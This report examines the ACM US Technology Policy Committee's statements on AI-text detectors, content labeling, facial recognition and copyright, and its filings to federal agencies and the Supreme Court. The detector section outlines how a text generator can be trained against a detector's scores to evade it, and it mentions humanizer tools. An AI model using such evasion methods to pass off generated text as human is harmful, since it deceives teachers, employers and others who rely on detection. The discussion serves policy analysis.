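A repository of recurring errors, such as a medical chatbot regularly confusing two drugs, would still be useful to other hospitals even if nobody could list every mistake. Outsiders already collect cases of harm in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. A provider's own repository could draw on its users' complaints, but the provider would then be publishing evidence against itself, and the principle gives it no particular reason to do so.

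### What the committee said about AI detectors

By the autumn of 2023, teachers wanted to know whether students had written their own essays, and employers were asking the same about job applications. USTPC responded on 6 October with the Detection Statement. ACM's *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023), the release that announced it, gives six recommendations:

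- Systems that automatically reject images and other media as AI-generated are acceptable only if the risk of false rejections is "exceedingly low" and people can appeal to a human.
- Institutions should generally not reject text automatically where the stakes are high, even if they allow appeals. Classroom assignments count as high stakes, as do applications for jobs, credit or a place at university.
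- Organisations that use detectors should adopt codes of conduct, handbooks or honour codes that require their people to follow the organisation's AI policy.
- People should be able to contest any adverse decision that relies even partly on an AI system's output.
- Staff who evaluate content should receive continuing training in how to check it.
- Governments and companies should spend more on research into better detection and its effects.

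According to ACM SIGAI's summary of the draft, a detector's output can be a useful preliminary assessment but should not count as proof. The committee did not ask institutions to stop using detectors altogether. In the release, Simson Garfinkel, the statement's lead author, went further than the first recommendation by encouraging all institutions to hold off on deploying systems that automatically detect and discard AI-generated material. The recommendation would allow such systems for images if they were accurate enough.

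Garfinkel also argued that the problem is open-ended, because anyone with a good detector can use it to build a generator that evades it. The generator produces many versions of a text, the detector scores how artificial each one looks, and training adjusts the generator towards the versions with the lowest scores. After enough rounds, the detector can no longer tell the generator's output from human writing. Someone may then build a better detector, but people can use that one to train the next generator too.

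If this is right, the funding that the committee wanted for detection research would also help people evade detection. But an evader needs repeated access to the detector, which its owner can restrict. Most students will not train a language model to avoid writing an essay, though they may pay for a tool from someone who has. The argument shows that no detector is guaranteed to stay reliable against a determined opponent, but experiments are needed to measure how well detectors work on ordinary text at a given time.

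### Why a small error rate can still be too high

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. Its detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It therefore flags 90 AI essays and 18 of the 900 human ones. So 18 of the 108 flagged essays, or about 17%, were the students' own work.

The result depends heavily on how many students cheat. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and varies the number of AI essays and the false alarm rate.

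| AI essays per 1,000 | Human share of flagged essays, 2% false alarms | Human share of flagged essays, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52% | 21% |
| 100 | 17% | 5% |
| 500 | 2% | 0.6% |

At a university where AI wrote only 20 of the essays, more than half of the students flagged at the 2% rate would be innocent. Running the same detector again would not help much, because whatever made an essay look artificial the first time would still be there. The university would need different evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student. The committee gives no number for "exceedingly low", and an administrator who hadn't done this calculation might think 2% was low enough.

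### Are detectors still unreliable?

In 2023 the committee had good grounds for claiming that detectors were neither accurate nor fair. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated.

The claim about accuracy is now partly out of date. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on passages of different kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. It remained accurate on very short passages and against a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to escape detection. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5%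 or less without getting worse at detecting AI text. Garfinkel's statement that nobody could reliably detect AI-generated text "today" was reasonable in October 2023, but it is no longer true of the best detector on text that is wholly human or wholly AI. The experiment did not cover images.

It doesn't refute Garfinkel's longer-term argument either, since someone could still train a generator specifically to evade Pangram, and the test used language models from 2025.

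The advice against automatic rejection has held up better than the claim about accuracy. A university system that checks 100,000 essays a year, 90,000 of them written by humans, would still wrongly flag 450 at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The other detectors in the experiment did worse than Pangram, so a student's chances of being judged correctly depend on which product the university bought. Many essays also mix human and AI writing. A student may write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar. Some teachers allow this and others forbid it, and a detector cannot show which rule applied.

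### Labels instead of guesses

Governments have adopted rules close to the 2023 transparency principle. Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have gone further in adopting disclosure than any other 2023 demand, though this does not show that ACM influenced the rules.

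Software that checks for a label doesn't have to guess as a detector does, because it looks for a mark that the provider added. Labels work best with people who aren't trying to deceive. Copying text into a new document removes the metadata, and someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to turn the marking off, so a teacher who suspects cheating will still be tempted to use a detector.

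ACM has relaxed the disclosure rules for its own publications. Its earlier authorship policy, quoted in the ACM RESPECT conference's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, allowed authors to create content with generative AI but required them to disclose it fully. The updated policy, quoted in the SIGCSE Technical Symposium's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, no longer expects authors to disclose every use of a language model and instead sets expectations for responsible use.

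This does not contradict the 2023 Principles, which concern applications and not authors, but it suggests that blanket disclosure becomes less informative as more people write with AI. Readers can hold a paper's author responsible for every sentence, however it was written. A notice is more useful to someone talking to a chatbot, who may not realise that it isn't a person.

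## What has the committee told the US government, and did it have any effect?

A federal agency that wants to make or change a rule normally publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and gives the public some weeks to comment. According to the text at the top of the Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), such notices are meant to give people "an opportunity to participate in the rule making". The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, but it doesn't have to follow them.

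An agency usually issues a request for information before it has proposed anything, and the request commits it to even less. In May 2023, for example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2023) asked for ideas for a national AI strategy. USTPC filed its response on 7 July, the last day allowed.

Agencies also receive many other comments. The Federal Election Commission received more than 2,000 on AI in campaign advertising. By the end of October 2023, a month before USTPC sent its own comment, the Copyright Office had received more than 9,000 on AI, according to the Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023). Agencies don't treat comments as votes, though, and an official may learn more from one good technical comment than from many copies of the same letter.

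The table lists eight AI-related filings from 2021 to 2023. The dates of the last six come from Medsker's annual report.

| Date | Recipient | Subject | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2021 | NIST | Framework for managing AI risks | Voluntary framework, January 2023 |
| 4 March 2022 | White House science office | National AI research plan | Updated plan, May 2023 |
| 7 July 2023 | White House science office | National AI priorities | President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
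| 7 August 2023 | Food and Drug Administration | AI in developing drugs | Draft guidance, January 2025 |
| 15 October 2023 | Federal Election Commission | Deceptive AI in campaign ads | No new rule, September 2024 |
| 24 October 2023 | Departments of State and Commerce | AI principles of the G7 group of rich democracies | G7 leaders agreed principles six days later |
| 29 November 2023 | Copyright Office | AI and copyright | Three-part report, 2024–25 |
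| 5 December 2023 | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies' own use of AI | Binding memo, March 2024; replaced in April 2025 |

The election case shows that an agency may be unable to act on even a persuasive comment. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the commission to confirm that its ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or recordings of things that never happened. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) reports that the commission decided not to revise its rules. Sean Cooksey, then its chair, argued that it had no legal authority to grant the petition. Congress had limited the ban to campaigns that pose as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and to anyone who poses as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money. The ban therefore doesn't cover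 a deepfake by someone outside any campaign who isn't asking for money. The commission did issue an interpretation confirming that the existing ban applies regardless of the technology used.

### NIST's risk framework

USTPC's 2021 comment to NIST was only a page long, plus an attachment. In it, the committee agreed with NIST's description of the task, commended ACM's Code of Ethics and the 2017 Statement, and offered a briefing. It didn't explain how an organisation should put the Statement's seven principles into practice, which is the main thing a risk framework has to explain.

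Under NIST's framework, a trustworthy AI system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The 2017 Statement also covered accountability, explanation, testing and bias, but had no separate principles on safety, security or privacy. NIST then divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and nothing in USTPC's filing resembles these.

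The overlap is weak evidence that NIST drew on ACM, because many other organisations had published similar lists. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) notes that a bipartisan House task force repeated many of the same principles in 2024. NIST did not follow ACM's more distinctive wording. The 2022 Statement, published three months before the framework, uses "interpretability" for the general procedure and "explainability" for a single decision. NIST uses "explainability" for the mechanism behind a system and "interpretability" for what its output means in context, which is nearly the reverse.

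The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Most of what the framework shares with the 2017 Statement could remain after that edit, though the passages on bias seem the most likely to be cut.

### The national research plan

In *Comments in Response to RFI* (Matthews, 2022), the committee supported all eight strategies in the existing research plan and asked the White House to emphasise two of them, on the ethical and social effects of AI and on its safety and security. The committee also wanted the "broadest possible definition" of AI, to include simpler automated decision systems, because a person who loses a benefit suffers the same harm whether the decision came from a neural network or a short formula.

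The committee then proposed much the same impact tiers that the 2022 Statement recommended seven months later. The most consequential systems would need independent verification, audit trails and an analysis of any failures. A system's tier would not depend on the algorithm's complexity or the company's size.

But a research plan was an odd place for this proposal, because it guides what federal agencies study and fund and can't require a landlord's screening software to keep an audit trail. The 2023 update kept the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international cooperation. The update fits USTPC's advice only because USTPC had endorsed the existing strategies. The government reopened the plan in 2025, and *Comments of ACT* (2025), from the trade group ACT | The App Association, was among the responses.

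### Copyright and the committee's own members

In November 2023 the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee asked the Copyright Office to protect academic research. The committee said that if the law required permission for every copyrighted work used to train a model, a chatbot company might accept the expense as a normal business cost. A university often could not, because research funders were unlikely to pay for contacting every copyright owner. Researchers working on problems such as deepfake detection might then have to use unrepresentative data or give up.

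The committee gave two examples of how wording can be too broad. A rule requiring informed consent for "research on human subjects" could, if read broadly, cover asking a few friends to try new software. When Congress was writing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, some parties wanted to exempt all "encryption research" from its ban on distributing tools that break copy protection. That would have let anyone distribute such a tool by attaching it to a self-published "research paper", so Congress wrote a narrower exception.

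Lee Hollaar, a USTPC member whom the committee quoted, argued that without a precise definition of AI "it makes little sense to consider special requirements for such systems". This is hard to reconcile with the committee's request for the broadest possible definition 20 months earlier. Both positions could hold if the rules depended on what a system does to people, since most academic experiments would then fall in a low tier, but the committee did not make that argument. It acknowledged that many ACM members are academics who do this kind of research, so they had a stake in its advice, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

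In May 2025 the Copyright Office released an advance version of its report on AI training. The report concluded that non-commercial research is likely to be lawful without permission if the system's output doesn't reproduce the works, and it advised against new legislation for now. This suits USTPC well, but the report isn't binding, because courts decide what counts as fair use (the doctrine that allows some copying without permission). Universities also had strong reasons to make the same case, so the outcome may not be due to USTPC.

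### The closest match between advice and policy

On 1 November 2023, OMB, the White House office that supervises federal agencies, published draft rules for the agencies' use of AI. In *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*, Friedler and Chen (2023) praised the draft for presuming that certain uses of AI affect people's rights and for setting minimum practices that an agency had to follow before using AI in those ways. USTPC had proposed something very similar in March 2022. The final memo required impact assessments, realistic testing and an independent evaluation, although the evaluators could work for the same agency if they had not helped develop the system.

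According to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), the office received 208 submissions between 2 November and 5 December. USTPC's arrived on the last day. It can't have caused the minimum practices, because they were already in the draft. USTPC's earlier advice could have contributed, but OMB could also have got the idea of tiers of risk from elsewhere, such as the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for its AI Act.

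The Trump administration replaced the Biden memo in April 2025. The new memo merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one called "high-impact", but kept requirements for testing, impact assessments and appeals. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. That advocacy led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document that "fed directly" into the Biden memo. Friedler worked on the Blueprint at the White House, and so has inside knowledge but also some stake in its importance. If their account is right, USTPC was at most one of many groups that influenced the policy.

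### Letters and testimony to Congress

USTPC called for a comprehensive privacy law in 2018, with no visible success. In June 2025, the software trade association SIIA was still meeting House staff to discuss federal privacy legislation (SIIA, 2025).

The committee used to testify before Congress fairly often. ACM's archive, which runs to 2017, lists testimony on electronic voting, privacy, identity cards and computer security, most recently in 2011. None of the testimony concerns AI, and the 2017 Statement is the only item in the archive with "algorithmic" in its title. The annual report for the year to June 2024 lists no letters or testimony to Congress on any subject. A search found no USTPC testimony on AI from other years either, though members may have testified as individuals.

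### The call to suspend facial recognition

On 30 June 2020 USTPC called for an immediate suspension of private and government use of facial recognition wherever this was "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial to established human and legal rights" (ACM, 2020). This was a much firmer position than it usually takes in comments. The committee had concluded that the technology too often produced results biased by ethnicity, race and gender. It also set out principles on accuracy, transparency, governance, risk management and accountability as a possible basis for later standards and laws.

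The condition about rights would normally still allow people to unlock their own phones with their faces, but it probably wouldn't allow police to use facial recognition to search for a suspect. James Hendler, then the chair, said that facial recognition had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was "not yet reliably unbiased enough" for decisions about people's lives, livelihoods and liberty. VentureBeat's headline, *ACM calls for governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition*, leaves the condition out.

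Hendler's reasoning also implies that the suspension could end once the systems became accurate for everyone. It leaves out the objection that a perfectly accurate system would be better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong.

Here too, "apolitical" can only mean favouring no party, because whether the police may use a technology is a political question that technical evidence about error rates can't settle alone. The list of allies that ACM put on the committee's page in 2021 supports that reading. It ranges from Common Cause, a liberal-leaning campaign group, to the free-market R Street Institute.

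Whether the call was legally lobbying depends on whether the committee was addressing legislators or only the companies and police forces that use the technology. ACM's announcement names no addressee or bill, but VentureBeat reported that the group had "urged lawmakers" to act. ACM SIGAI quoted an award citation that used the word more loosely, praising Barbara Simons, the committee's founding chair, for "effecting change through lobbying and public education", although some of that work was for other organisations.

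The movement to restrict facial recognition was already under way when the committee published its statement. Boston's city council had passed a ban on 24 June, six days earlier, and members of Congress had introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on 25 June. The bill died without a vote. Biometric Update's *ACM's U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension* covered the statement together with the news that Boston's mayor had signed the city's ban. Campaigners also used the statement. The ACLU's *Facial Recognition Moratorium and Divestment Letter* cites it in a footnote, next to NIST's 2019 tests of how error rates differ between demographic groups.

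### The Supreme Court brief

Eight days later USTPC filed a brief in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. The Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who is entitled to see information commits this crime by looking at it for an improper purpose.

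*Brief for Amicus Curiae United States Technology Policy Committee of the ACM* (2020) formally supported neither side, but its reading of the law favoured Van Buren. The Act doesn't mention purpose, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The committee was mainly concerned with public websites. When someone visits a web page, their browser requests a copy from the site's server, which sends one. The committee argued that a company that sets up its server to send pages to everybody has authorised everybody to access them, whatever its terms of service say. Otherwise, companies could make a use of their site a crime by banning it in those terms.

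This affects research on algorithms because outsiders often test them by scraping, or using software to collect data from many web pages. The brief gives 20 examples of such research. In one, researchers collected search results on 855,000 job candidates from résumé search engines to look for gender bias. Another used 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and Fiverr to check whether race and gender were related to customer reviews and search rankings. If breaking a website's terms were a crime, companies could threaten the researchers studying them with prosecution, and the third-party testing that the 2022 Statement later asked for would be much riskier.

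The argument also helps scrapers the committee may not have had in mind. It protects scraping "for whatever purpose", which would include collecting personal information to train a chatbot. Three years later, the 2023 Principles asked for a way to opt out of that. The two positions are compatible because the brief concerned only one law and pointed out that copyright, contract and other laws still applied. However, those laws give little help to a person whose details appear on someone else's page.

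The Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three in an opinion that the Knight Institute's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) dates to 3 June 2021. It held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. The ruling settled a disagreement between regional appeals courts, which Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* calls a "decade-plus-old circuit split".

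USTPC got the narrow reading of the Act it wanted, but not a clear rule about public websites. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California came close to USTPC's position when it found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act.

Several other groups asked for the same result. The American Antitrust Institute's *Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* notes that the ruling was consistent with a brief from the R Street Institute, which the American Antitrust Institute and four other groups had joined. Van Buren's lawyers had also argued for a narrow reading, so the Court would very likely have heard the main argument without USTPC.

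### Is there evidence that the advice caused anything?

Citations are the easiest form of influence to document. ACM reported that the European Commission's top scientific advisers had cited the 2017 principles in a report on cybersecurity policy. The citation shows that the advisers knew of the principles, but the only recommendation ACM mentions from the report is for global cooperation on cybersecurity, which has little to do with algorithmic transparency.

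Similarity between USTPC's advice and a later rule is weaker evidence of influence when many others wanted the same thing, as they did for OMB's memo and *Van Buren*. A convincing case would need something like a change between an agency's draft and final text that USTPC and few others had requested, or an official who remembered being persuaded. No such evidence has turned up for any of the filings in the table. The "Outcomes of Note" section of Medsker's annual report lists social media posts, newsletters, press work and two webinars, but no example of an agency adopting the committee's advice.

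ACM has been more willing to claim results in Europe than in the US. Its summer 2025 newsletter had an item headed "Impact of ETPC Recommendations", about the European committee's advice on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of the policy items in that issue came from USTPC.

USTPC may have had influence despite the missing evidence. Its members also advise the government personally. In 2020, Hendler sat on an advisory committee of the Department of Homeland Security, and Simons has chaired a special committee on election security for the US Election Assistance Commission. If a conversation with one of them changes an official's mind, the public record may never show it, and part of the credit would belong to that person rather than to USTPC.

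A search found no USTPC filings to US agencies from 2025 or 2026, including among the roughly 10,000 comments that the White House received in 2025 when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan. IAPP's *AI in every home* analysed those comments. The search may have missed some filings, because AIhub's review of 2025 mentions official recommendations.
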